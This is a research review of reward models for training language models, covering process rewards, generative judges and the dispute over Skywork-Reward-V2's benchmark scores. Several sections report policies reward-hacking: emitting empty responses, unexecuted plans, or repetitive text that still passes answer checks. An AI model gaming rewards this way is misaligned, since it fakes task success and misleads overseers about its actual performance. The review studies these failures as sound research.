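The following invented solution has a mistake in its third step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Credit as a sum | 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Credit as a minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

If step rewards are summed, the policy learns to write more openings like steps 1 and 2, even though the solution fails. It can also get more reward by adding steps that score well. Taking the minimum step reward instead prevents extra steps from raising the total. PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each step's reward $r$ by a weight proportional to $e^{-r/T}$, with $T=0.1$, which gives step 3 in the example almost all the weight.

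The team trained their process reward model on PRM800K, and the model scored 57.5 on ProcessBench. They then trained three Qwen policies on about 8,000 MATH problems, with 64 problems per training step and eight responses per problem. The table gives average accuracy over five maths tests, using each run's best saved checkpoint.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer checks only | Process rewards only | Process rewards, answer checks on 10% of problems |
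|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with process rewards alone worked about as well as training with answer checks, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% as many steps. Mixing the two did best for all three models. The mixture's average of 53.3 on five tests for one model is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on a score of 82.5% on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The other two versions scored 60.0% on that test. On the other four tests, the three PURE versions of this model average between 45.3 and 46.0. A PRIME policy trained from the same starting model averages 46.7 on those four tests and 48.9 on all five.

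Training of the Qwen2.5-Math policies collapsed at step 25 with summed rewards, and by step 80 average accuracy was around 30, well below the starting model's. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. Then, at about step 270, the process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on process rewards alone and called it inevitable.

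By that point the policy was writing empty responses or phrases such as "Thank you". The process reward model scores each step using only the text so far, so the score cannot reflect that nothing will follow. Other settings led to different failures. With summed rewards the policy wrote plans for solutions without carrying them out, and with one baseline calculation it put everything into one very long step.

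Adding answer checks for 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented the collapse in the main runs. But when the team doubled the weight of the process rewards, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The checking program marked them correct, and training collapsed within five steps.

PURE therefore supports DeepSeek's warning about reward hacking but weakens the conclusion DeepSeek drew from it, because a few known answers were enough to make process rewards useful. However, the runs lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps, while R1-Zero, a far larger model, trained for 10,400. Cheng and colleagues also used only one process reward model, so their experiments can't show whether one with a higher ProcessBench score would have delayed the collapse.

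## 2024 to 2026: Reward models that write out their judgement

Most of the reward models described so far return a score without explanation. From 2024, researchers trained more reward models to write an assessment first, so that a model could redo a calculation or check a claim before scoring. They needed ways to teach useful assessments from data that mostly records only which response is better, and to turn the assessment into a score.

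### The probability of "Yes"

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained Google's open Gemma models to judge maths solutions. The simpler version learns to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, and the solution's score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes".

A second version checks the solution step by step in writing before it answers. Two sampled checks of the same solution can disagree, so the team averaged the probability over $K=32$ checks:

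$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{problem, solution, check }k)$$

Three checks that give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for example, produce a score of 0.6.

Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks for training. It was given a reference solution, which made mistakes easier to find, and the team kept only checks that reached the right verdict. The trained verifier works without a reference solution. In one GSM8K problem, two streaming services cost $10 each before a discount, but the solution being checked counts only one. A scalar reward model gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The verifier identified the missing service and gave the solution 0.0015.

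Without written checks, the generative verifier did about as well as the scalar model or slightly better, so most of the benefit came from writing out the checks. The table shows accuracy on maths questions from MMLU when each verifier picked from 32 solutions. Both had trained only on primary-school problems.

| MMLU subject | No selection | Scalar | Written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
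| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The lead grows with difficulty, although the last two subjects have only 100 questions each. On MATH500, the written checks matched the scalar model's best-of-32 result with only five solutions per problem. But at 32 checks per solution, that requires 160 written checks per problem, compared with 32 quick scores for the scalar model.

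### DeepSeek-GRM: principles and votes

There is no obvious standard for judging a story or a piece of advice, as there is for checking a maths solution. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained DeepSeek-GRM to write its own principles for each prompt. The model then critiques the responses against those principles and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10. It can score one response or compare several.

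Training began with 186,000 sampled judgements that agreed with the preference data, plus about 1.07 million general instruction examples. It then used GRPO on 237,000 examples from internal and public sources, including UltraFeedback and Skywork's pairs. A judgement received a reward of +1 if it scored the best response above all the others and −1 otherwise, so no one had to grade the principles or the criticism.

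The team uses more computation by sampling up to 32 judgements and adding up their scores. A second, scalar reward model predicts whether each judgement is right, and only the half it rates most likely to be right count towards the total. The second model changes the result in this invented example.

| Judgement | Score for A | Score for B | Second model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.9 |
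| 2 | 7 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |

B wins by 28 to 26 when all four judgements count. With only the two highest-rated judgements, A wins by 15 to 11.

Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar model with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same preference data. Both models started from Google's Gemma 2 27B.

| Model | RewardBench | RMB | PPE, human votes | PPE, checkable answers |
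|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 69.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 69.7 | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements and second model | 90.4 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 63.2 |

DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 with a single judgement, against 68.6 for the scalar model, but the scalar model scored higher on both parts of PPE even when DeepSeek-GRM made 32 judgements. Frick and colleagues had found that PPE's human-vote test predicts the results of DPO training. DeepSeek-GRM also had the advantage of training on the instruction examples, which a scalar model can't learn from because they contain no preferences.

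DeepSeek-GRM is weak at judging checkable answers, apparently because it cannot solve the problems. Giving it a reference answer raised its accuracy on them from 59.8% to 91.6%.

The principles helped less than the design might suggest. Removing them lowered the finished model's average from 69.9 to 67.5. In an earlier test on RewardBench's Chat Hard category, GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles and 75.9 with principles it wrote itself. Its score rose to 77.8 when the team kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, which requires knowing the answers.

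### RM-R1: solving the problem before judging

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek's published scores for comparison in *RM-R1* because the model weights, which DeepSeek's team had promised to release, were not available to them. They released their own models, data and code. RM-R1 compares two responses and ends with "A" or "B" rather than a score.

RM-R1 first classifies the prompt as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning prompt, it solves the problem itself and compares the responses with its solution. For a chat prompt, it writes weighted criteria. For a prompt about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It then identified symptoms in one response that are not typical of the disease.

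The versions built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chatbots learned this format from about 8,700 examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts and got about a quarter of the verdicts wrong. OpenAI's o3 was then given the correct verdicts and rewrote those drafts. GRPO training on another 64,000 pairs gave a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

Most of the pairs came from Skywork's v0.2 set. Chen and colleagues found that in every pair that this set took from magpie-ultra, the rejected response contained a stray marker of the kind that opens a chat turn, and the chosen response did not. A reward model could learn to look for the marker instead of judging the maths or code. The team removed all these pairs, by its estimate about 30% of the dataset.

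For a fairer test of the written reasoning, the team also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same data to give only the verdict.

| Training of the 32B model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| RM-R1 | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

The two score almost the same on RewardBench, the older benchmark, but RM-R1 leads by seven points on RMB. RM-R1 was also trained on the Claude and o3 examples, so the difference comes from those examples as well as the reasoning.

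### J1: the order of the responses

A judge that compares two responses can change its verdict when their order is reversed. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this fault in judges that Meta built from Llama models. It used 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses. For 17,000 pairs, based on real user prompts, a language model wrote the rejected response by answering a distorted version of the prompt. The other 5,000 contrasted correct and incorrect solutions to MATH problems.

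The basic training reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A stricter version gave 1 only if the judge was right with the two responses shown in both orders. The team also trained a judge that scores each response separately from 0 to 10. Its reward was 1 if the better response got the higher score, so it could learn to score from pairs alone.

The table shows results for the 8B judges on PPE's checkable answers. The last column counts verdicts that changed with the order of the responses. For the version that scores responses separately, it counts equal scores instead.

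| Version | Right in the first order (%) | Right in both orders (%) | Changed or tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reward | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Reward for both orders | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Separate scores | not applicable | 53.8 | 9.4 |

More than a third of the basic version's verdicts depended on the order of the responses. The version that scores each response separately looks much better mainly because it leaves fewer cases undecided. If each tie counts as half right, it scores 58.5%, almost the same as the other versions when they see the responses in only one order.

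When trained from Llama 3.3 70B, J1 averaged 69.6 on PPE, compared with 67.5 for DeepSeek's scalar model. J1 scored higher on questions with checkable answers (72.9 against 66.7), but the scalar model scored higher on human votes (68.3 against 66.3).

### NVIDIA's open judges

NVIDIA trained its judge, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM, on the human preferences it released with *HelpSteer3-Preference* in 2025. The dataset has 40,476 pairs under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which permits commercial use. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code.

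The team used reinforcement learning similar to DeepSeek-GRM's. It first tried Llama 3.3 70B Instruct without success, then switched to a Nemotron model already trained to reason before answering. The team concluded that a generative judge needs to be able to reason this way from the start.

The next judge takes a principle as part of its input. A user of NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle* (2025) supplies a prompt, a response and a principle such as "correctness". The model reasons in writing about whether the response satisfies the principle and ends with "Yes" or "No". The reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

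$$r=\log P(\text{Yes})-\log P(\text{No})$$

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.2, and equal probabilities give 0. This reward can separate responses more finely than a grade from 1 to 10. The model scores one response at a time, so the order of responses can't bias it.

NVIDIA built this judge from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The training data, also part of HelpSteer3, covers 77,564 responses, each with up to three comments written by people. The company released the weights in October 2025 under the NVIDIA Open Model License.

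The last column below shows results on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct from incorrect answers in 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The other columns show results on RM-Bench.

| Model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| 49B judge | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 82.7 | 75.1 |
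| 32B judge with principles | 80.4 | 92.0 | 77.0 | 95.5 | 86.2 | 81.4 |

The first two models were trained on the same preferences. The 49B judge's lead on RM-Bench comes entirely from maths and code, while chat and safety scores hardly changed. Maths and code are also where the reasoning skills of its starting model should help most, so some of the lead may come from that model rather than from the written judgement.

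Scores also depend on the choice of training data. A scalar model trained only on the multilingual part of the dataset reached 82.4 on RM-Bench, almost level with the 49B judge, and another trained on the English parts reached 73.7 on JudgeBench. Averaging 32 judgements raised the 49B judge's scores to 84.0 on RM-Bench and 78.6 on JudgeBench.

The 32B judge improved most on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. It scored 83.4 on these, against the 49B judge's 71.2. RM-R1's best 32B model came within 2.3 points of the 32B judge on RM-Bench overall but scored only 66.0 on JudgeBench.

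NVIDIA followed these with two-pass "branch-and-rethink" judges and with 235B-parameter judges for its Nemotron 3 Nano and Super models. It released a judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026.

### The cost of a judgement

A scalar model needs about as much computation to score a response as a language model needs to read it and write one token. J1's judgements were usually 300 to 500 tokens long, and RM-R1's training allowed up to 8,192. *HelpSteer3-Preference* estimated that a generative judgement takes more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar score. Voting over 32 samples raises that to more than 3,200 times.

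At 400 tokens per judgement, the reinforcement learning run described at the start of this report, with about 272,000 responses, would need roughly 109 million tokens of judgement. A judge that compares responses in pairs, as PairRanker does, would need even more, because eight responses to a prompt take 56 judgements instead of eight.

NVIDIA's researchers considered generative judges much less practical for RLHF and used their scalar models to train a policy. Liu and colleagues also described the computation these judges require as an obstacle to using them at large scale in training. They pointed out that sampling eight judgements in parallel takes little longer than sampling one, but this doesn't reduce the computation needed.

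### Accuracy at different sizes

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) compared scalar and generative models on seven preference datasets, including RewardBench 2 and two writing tests. The Alibaba team's own judges and the RM-R1 models in the comparison started from versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The table gives average accuracy.

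| Model | 7B or 8B | 32B, or 70B for scalar |
|---|---|---|
| Best scalar model | 68.7 (Skywork, v0.2) | 71.8 (INF-ORM) |
| Starting model of the generative judges, only prompted | 52.1 | 66.7 |
| RM-R1 | 57.6 | 70.4 |
| Alibaba team's judge | 63.4 | 73.0 |

The paper reports a score of 64.8 for its small judge, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4. Scalar models of the small size scored clearly higher than either figure. Generative judges gained 10 to 13 points at the larger size, while scalar models gained three. The paper concludes that generative reward models benefit more from size.

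Much of the generative gain came from the starting models, whose scores rose by 14.6 points with size before any training as judges. That training added 11 points to the Alibaba team's small judge but only six to the large one. Chen and colleagues, however, had found that larger models gained more from training when they started with ordinary Qwen2.5 chatbots.

The comparison includes only one large scalar model. It and the best small scalar model come from different developers, though both were trained on many of the same public datasets. A controlled test would train both kinds of reward model from the same model family, at several sizes and on the same pairs. Even in these results, the 70B scalar model beat RM-R1's 32B version and needed only one pass per response.

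### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, and the usual training reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a sound argument. Wang and colleagues measured how often judges reached the correct verdict with flawed criticism by comparing their criticisms with human ones in HelpSteer3. They found flawed criticism in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a 7B RM-R1 model. In one example, a judge called two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and preferred the first for its structure, while the human annotator had preferred it because the second contained errors.

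These percentages depend on another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did the comparing. The method was about 92% accurate in a validation on only 49 examples. A criticism can also be sound without matching the one a person wrote.

To fix this, the team also rewarded the judge for criticism that matches a person's main points. A wrong verdict scores 0, and a correct one scores 1, plus a bonus if the match is close enough. Most datasets have no written criticism, so the team trained a second reward model on HelpSteer3 to predict the bonus, and kept training it as the judge changed. The bonus raised the 7B judge's average from 61.6 to 63.4.

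The flawed criticisms also weaken a common argument for generative judges, that people can read the assessment and see why a response scored well. The stated reason may have had little to do with the verdict.

### Generalisation and resistance to exploitation

Supporters say that generative judges generalise better to unfamiliar tasks. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose generative verifiers trained on primary-school problems and did better than scalar models on harder ones, although they had also learned from Gemini's written checks, which the scalar models never saw. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-GRM performed more evenly across benchmarks, but their scalar model did better on PPE, which is a counterexample.

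There is less evidence that generative judges are harder to exploit. Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure this, because over-optimisation appears only when someone selects responses or trains a model for high scores. Zhang and colleagues left reinforcement learning with their verifiers to later work, as did Liu and colleagues. The experiments with RM-R1 and J1 measured benchmark accuracy.

Wang and colleagues trained policies with two generative judges, but not with a scalar model for comparison. The policy trained with the bonus-trained judge won 52% of comparisons on a newer version of Arena Hard, compared with 39% for the other policy, and its responses were shorter. Each run lasted 100 steps, whereas over-optimisation in the PURE experiments, which used a different kind of reward model, appeared only after about 270 steps.

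Their best-of-N results include a possible sign of exploitation. The starting policy solved 77.1% of the problems in HumanEval+, a coding test. When a judge trained only on verdicts chose among its responses, the figure fell to 76.3% with two responses, 75.8% with four and 75.0% with eight. The test has 164 problems, so the drop is three or four problems. When the judge trained on human criticism chose among eight responses, accuracy rose to 86.0%.

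## July 2025 to March 2026: Skywork-Reward-V2 and the dispute over its scores

On 2 July 2025, Liu and colleagues at Skywork introduced Skywork-Reward-V2, a second generation of eight reward models. All are scalar models trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and the largest have 8 billion parameters. The best two beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks in Skywork's comparison, mostly by wide margins. The team credited its training data, 40 million preference pairs called SynPref-40M. It released the models' weights but not the data. That same month, a developer of rival models questioned the scores.

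### Gold and silver labels

The pairs came from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face. In over 99% of them, a language model wrote the prompt, the responses or both. More than 95% are in English, and requests for information or code make up almost three-quarters.

Liu and colleagues started from the 80,000 pairs of Skywork's v0.2 dataset. For each pair, language models first noted the type of task, how objective and controversial the preference was, what a good answer needed, and a guideline for judging it. Annotators then followed the guideline to choose the better response, and the team called the results gold labels. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual questions and could consult other language models, but they made the final decision themselves.

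Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, worked on this for about nine months. At their average of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, they would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than 0.5% of the number of pairs in the final training set. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

Language models supplied the silver labels, which the team used for most of the training. The work ran in eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold pairs. If $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that the model gives to the correct response in a gold pair, the team retrieved $k$ similar pairs from the unchecked pool:

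$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. At $p=0.7$, the formula gives 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, so the team retrieved three pairs. At $p=0.95$, it retrieved one. It retrieved eight for every gold pair that the model got wrong, so the new data concentrated on areas where the model was weak.

Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs. Their instructions included up to eight similar gold pairs and their human verdicts as examples. The team sampled each model's judgement repeatedly, took its most common verdict and combined these verdicts across models. This first stage produced about a million pairs.

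### Filtering the other 39 million

In the second stage, two reward models sorted the remaining pairs without further human work. They were the best model from the first stage and the gold reward model, which was trained only on pairs that people had checked.

If the first-stage model's preference matched a pair's published label, the pair needed no new label. Otherwise, the language models labeled it, again with gold examples. The team kept a pair only if the published label matched the gold reward model's preference and that of either the first-stage model or the language models.

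The two stages left 26 million pairs, and the team trained seven of the eight models on them. For the eighth, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, the team also used the 14 million discarded pairs, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. On Skywork's GitHub page, Liu and colleagues call this model experimental and recommend it only for research.

People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had flipped. When the team filtered with its two first-generation reward models instead, the figures were 71% and 60%.

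### The scores

The best earlier open model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, was also trained on Skywork's data. According to Ghazaryan and Dönmez, its developers used the v0.2 pairs and added a grade from GPT-4o for how much better each chosen response was. The last column of the table lists the language models used for labelling, whose votes are combined into a single judgment.

| Benchmark | INF-ORM, 70B | V2, Qwen3 8B | V2, Llama 3.1 8B | V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | Combined language models |
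|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| PPE, human votes | 64.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 75.7 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 64.4 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 81.2 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 82.6 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 82.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| Average | 73.8 | 79.3 | 85.8 | 88.6 | 86.0 |

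Even the version with 1.7 billion weights averaged 75.2, ahead of INF-ORM. The largest change was on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. INF-ORM got 54.0% of them right, while the Llama 8B model got 86.5% and the 40M model got 93.5%.

The 8B model scored below INF-ORM, 81.2 to 86.2, on the Ties questions in RewardBench 2, which have several correct answers. The smallest V2 model scored 34.0.

Some of the comparison scores differ between sources. Skywork's older 8B model has an RM-Bench score of 72.1 on the GitHub page but 64.7 in the paper. Differences of this size matter when comparing the older models with one another, but they are small next to the new models' lead.

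### Which parts of the method helped

To find out what the curation contributed, the team repeated it on an earlier pool of 16 million pairs. The table gives average benchmark scores for reward models trained on all the data collected up to each round.

| Treatment of the pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human labels | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
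| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus discarded pairs with flipped labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

In the second stage, training on another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. The team also trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The best averaged 69.4, and a model trained on all the datasets together averaged 68.9. An 8B model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the pool, beat INF-ORM.

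A separate experiment tested what annotators need. The team started from a reward model that averaged 71.0 and added pairs labelled in three ways. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average by 0.4 points. Those who also had task descriptions and guidelines raised it by 1.1 points, and those who followed the full protocol, with search engines and other tools, raised it by 3.2. The three groups used different pairs, and reward models trained on those pairs beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that.

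Under the full protocol, the "human" labels also come partly from language models. Annotators working without language models matched the gold labels on 81% of objective questions, while language models shown similar gold examples matched 93%. People using language models produced the gold labels, which may favour the language models in this comparison.

All these experiments measure success by the same public benchmarks. If the training pool contained benchmark material, better filtering could raise the scores partly by keeping that material.

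### Zhilin Wang's objections

Zhilin Wang, who had built competing reward models at NVIDIA, responded in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. One of those models, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, averages 71.6 in Skywork's comparison. Wang wrote that if the new scores were real, other developers could stop training reward models and use Skywork's.

Wang doubted Skywork-Reward-V2's scores. Skywork had released the training data for its first generation but not for the second, so outsiders could not check whether it contained benchmark questions. The July paper also did not test the reward models by using them to train a policy. Wang found it implausible that one model could make large gains on seven benchmarks at once, because earlier models' scores on some of them were almost unrelated. The correlation between PPE's human votes and RewardBench 2, for example, was 0.03.

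The low correlation is weak evidence against Skywork. Many of the earlier models had trained on similar data and scored within a narrow range, where small differences can easily change their ranking. The correlation is also of little use for judging a model trained on over 300 times as many pairs as the first generation.

Compared with INF-ORM, the ordinary Llama 8B model makes about a third fewer errors on RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and PPE's human votes. The reduction is just over half on RMB and PPE's checkable answers, and 71% on RM-Bench. RewardBench 2 came out only a month before the models, and most of its prompts were previously unreleased, so it offered the least opportunity for leakage. The gain there suggests real improvement. The gain on RM-Bench deserves the most suspicion because it is much larger than the others.

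Wang found the JudgeBench result most surprising, because the benchmark's difficult questions should favour models that can reason in writing. The 40M model has 8B parameters and writes nothing, while OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting uses thousands of tokens per question. Skywork had averaged the benchmark's four subjects equally, but the official score gives every pair the same weight. By Skywork's method, o3-mini leads the 40M model by 86.2 to 83.4. By the official method, Wang measured 82 for the 40M model, slightly ahead of o3-mini's 80.9.

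### Removing five letters

Wang couldn't search the training data, so he or she looked for signs of overfitting in the models instead. JudgeBench has 154 knowledge questions taken from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The prompts ask for the answer letter to be repeated five times, as in KKKKK. Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. Each response still gave its answer once, so a reward model that judges the content should score about the same.

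| Skywork model | Original | Edited | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First generation, 8B, v0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| First generation, 8B, v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

Each question is worth 0.65 points, so the 40M model got 21 fewer questions right after the edit, and the ordinary Llama model got seven fewer. On the unedited questions, Wang's scores for the three V2 models differ from Skywork's by only one to three questions, so a loss of 21 is too large to come from differences in how the test was run.

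The 14-question difference between the two Llama models is less certain. Wang reported only totals, not how many verdicts changed in each direction. If the edit only turned right verdicts into wrong ones, and the two models' changes were independent, the standard error of the difference is about five questions, and 14 would be strong evidence of a real difference. But if another 14 verdicts had changed in each direction in each model and cancelled out, the standard error would be about nine, and chance could explain the gap. Publishing the verdict for each question would settle this.

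The smaller drops probably have an innocent explanation. Repeating the letter may make the answer easier to find. Skywork released v0.1 in September 2024, before JudgeBench appeared, and that model still lost 5.5 points. The ordinary V2 Llama model lost slightly less than v0.1, so the test gives no particular reason to distrust the version that Skywork recommends for most uses.

The test is evidence that the 40M model relies on the format. It doesn't establish that JudgeBench questions were in the training data, because other questions with the same instruction could have had the same effect. The extra 14 million pairs also make simple copying a less likely explanation, because a correctly labeled JudgeBench pair would have entered that group with its label reversed and taught the model the wrong answer. Wang acknowledged that the design was imperfect and the result not definitive.

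### Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Wang also suggested that Llama 3.1 might be a source of contamination, in combination with the preference data. As evidence, Wang cited Llama's lead over Qwen3 of 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, describing the models as "trained on the exact same preference data". But these figures come from the 40M model, which was also trained on the additional flipped pairs. On identical data, Llama leads by 10.2 points on RM-Bench and 6.6 on JudgeBench. Wang also gave Llama a 6.4-point lead on the average of all seven benchmarks, and that figure does compare models trained on the same data.

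A lead of 10 points is still large for two base models of the same size. Liu and colleagues later trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on their curated pairs, and it averaged 82.8, about halfway between Qwen3 at 79.3 and Llama at 85.8. Llama is therefore less of an outlier than it appears when compared only with Qwen3, although it remains well ahead on RM-Bench, where Gemma scored 86.1.

The release dates also count against the simplest version of the idea, that the models had trained on the finished benchmark pairs. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 came out in mid-2024, before RM-Bench, RMB, PPE and JudgeBench, so they can't have done so. Qwen3 came out in 2025 and could have, yet it did worst of the three. All of them may have been trained on the older maths, coding and knowledge questions that researchers used to build these benchmarks.

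Changing the data matters more than changing the base model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) includes experiments with a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B and trained on Skywork's older v0.2 pairs. That model scored 66.9 on RM-Bench. The same base model scored 19 points higher when trained on the new pairs.

### The authors' additions

By March 2026, Skywork's team had expanded the paper. The ICLR conference version has a new title, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, and an added claim of strong downstream performance in its abstract.

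The first additions concern contamination. The original filter had removed any pair that shared 13 consecutive words with the first prompt of a benchmark item. The team now searched both prompts and responses for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, and had a large Qwen3 model judge whether each match was contamination. It confirmed none of the new matches. This answers part of Wang's criticism, but Wang had also warned about paraphrased questions and reordered multiple-choice options, which a search for shared words can miss. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes the same weakness and adds that test material can enter training data indirectly, through datasets derived from a benchmark. The team gave no error rate for the Qwen3 judge.

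The expanded paper lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the language models used in the final stage of labelling. Both were released in August 2025, but Skywork had already published the reward models in July, with the same benchmark scores. So at least these two models can't have been used to label the data for the released weights.

The team also added the missing training experiment. It used four reward models to train two policies that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The policy scores are averages over four chat tests, including two versions of Arena Hard, all graded by language models.

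| Reward model | Benchmark average | Policy from Llama 3.1 8B | Policy from Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, fine-tuning only | not applicable | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| First generation, 8B, v0.2 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| First generation, 27B, v0.2 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| None, developer's own chat version | not applicable | 40.2 | 51.2 |

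For both policies, reward models with higher benchmark averages also gave better results. In the cleanest comparison, between the two 8B reward models that share a base model, the new data improved the Llama policy by 9.3 points and the Qwen policy by 6.4. Shared lineage between reward model and policy, which Malik and colleagues had found important for PPO, can't explain these results, because the Llama-based V2 model also gave the best result for Qwen.

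This is good evidence that the ordinary 8B model is useful, but the test favours it because the team took the training prompts from its own pool of preference data, which resembles what the V2 models had learned from. The team also didn't train a policy with the 40M model, INF-ORM or any other developer's reward model.

The team also compared the reward models with human judgements on an internal test set. The 8B model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, the 4B model 75.6% and the 1.7B model 71.0%, against 74.3% for GPT-4o. The results are close to those on PPE's public votes, where the 1.7B model is level with GPT-4o and the 8B model leads it by 9.6 points, compared with 6.9 on the internal test. If leaked questions had greatly inflated the PPE score, the 8B model's lead should have shrunk more on the internal test. An outside group would still need to repeat that test, since the team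 that ran it also built the training data.

### The cost of showing the data

In February 2026, the Hugging Face model card for Skywork's Qwen3 8B version still linked to no training data, and in April Skywork's GitHub page listed eight models but no dataset. Readers had asked for SynPref-40M on the Hugging Face page for Liu and colleagues' paper, but no reply had appeared there by 1 May. The paper does describe licence and attribution files for the dataset, and states that the sources permit redistribution.

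Wang argues more broadly that leaderboards reward this kind of secrecy. When developers publish their training pairs, others can find any overlap with a benchmark, as happened to Skywork in 2024. A developer who publishes only weights can still take first place, with little risk that anyone will discover an overlap. Wang compares this to George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad won't pay extra for quality, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, developers who work openly might give up on reward models if users see only the scores.

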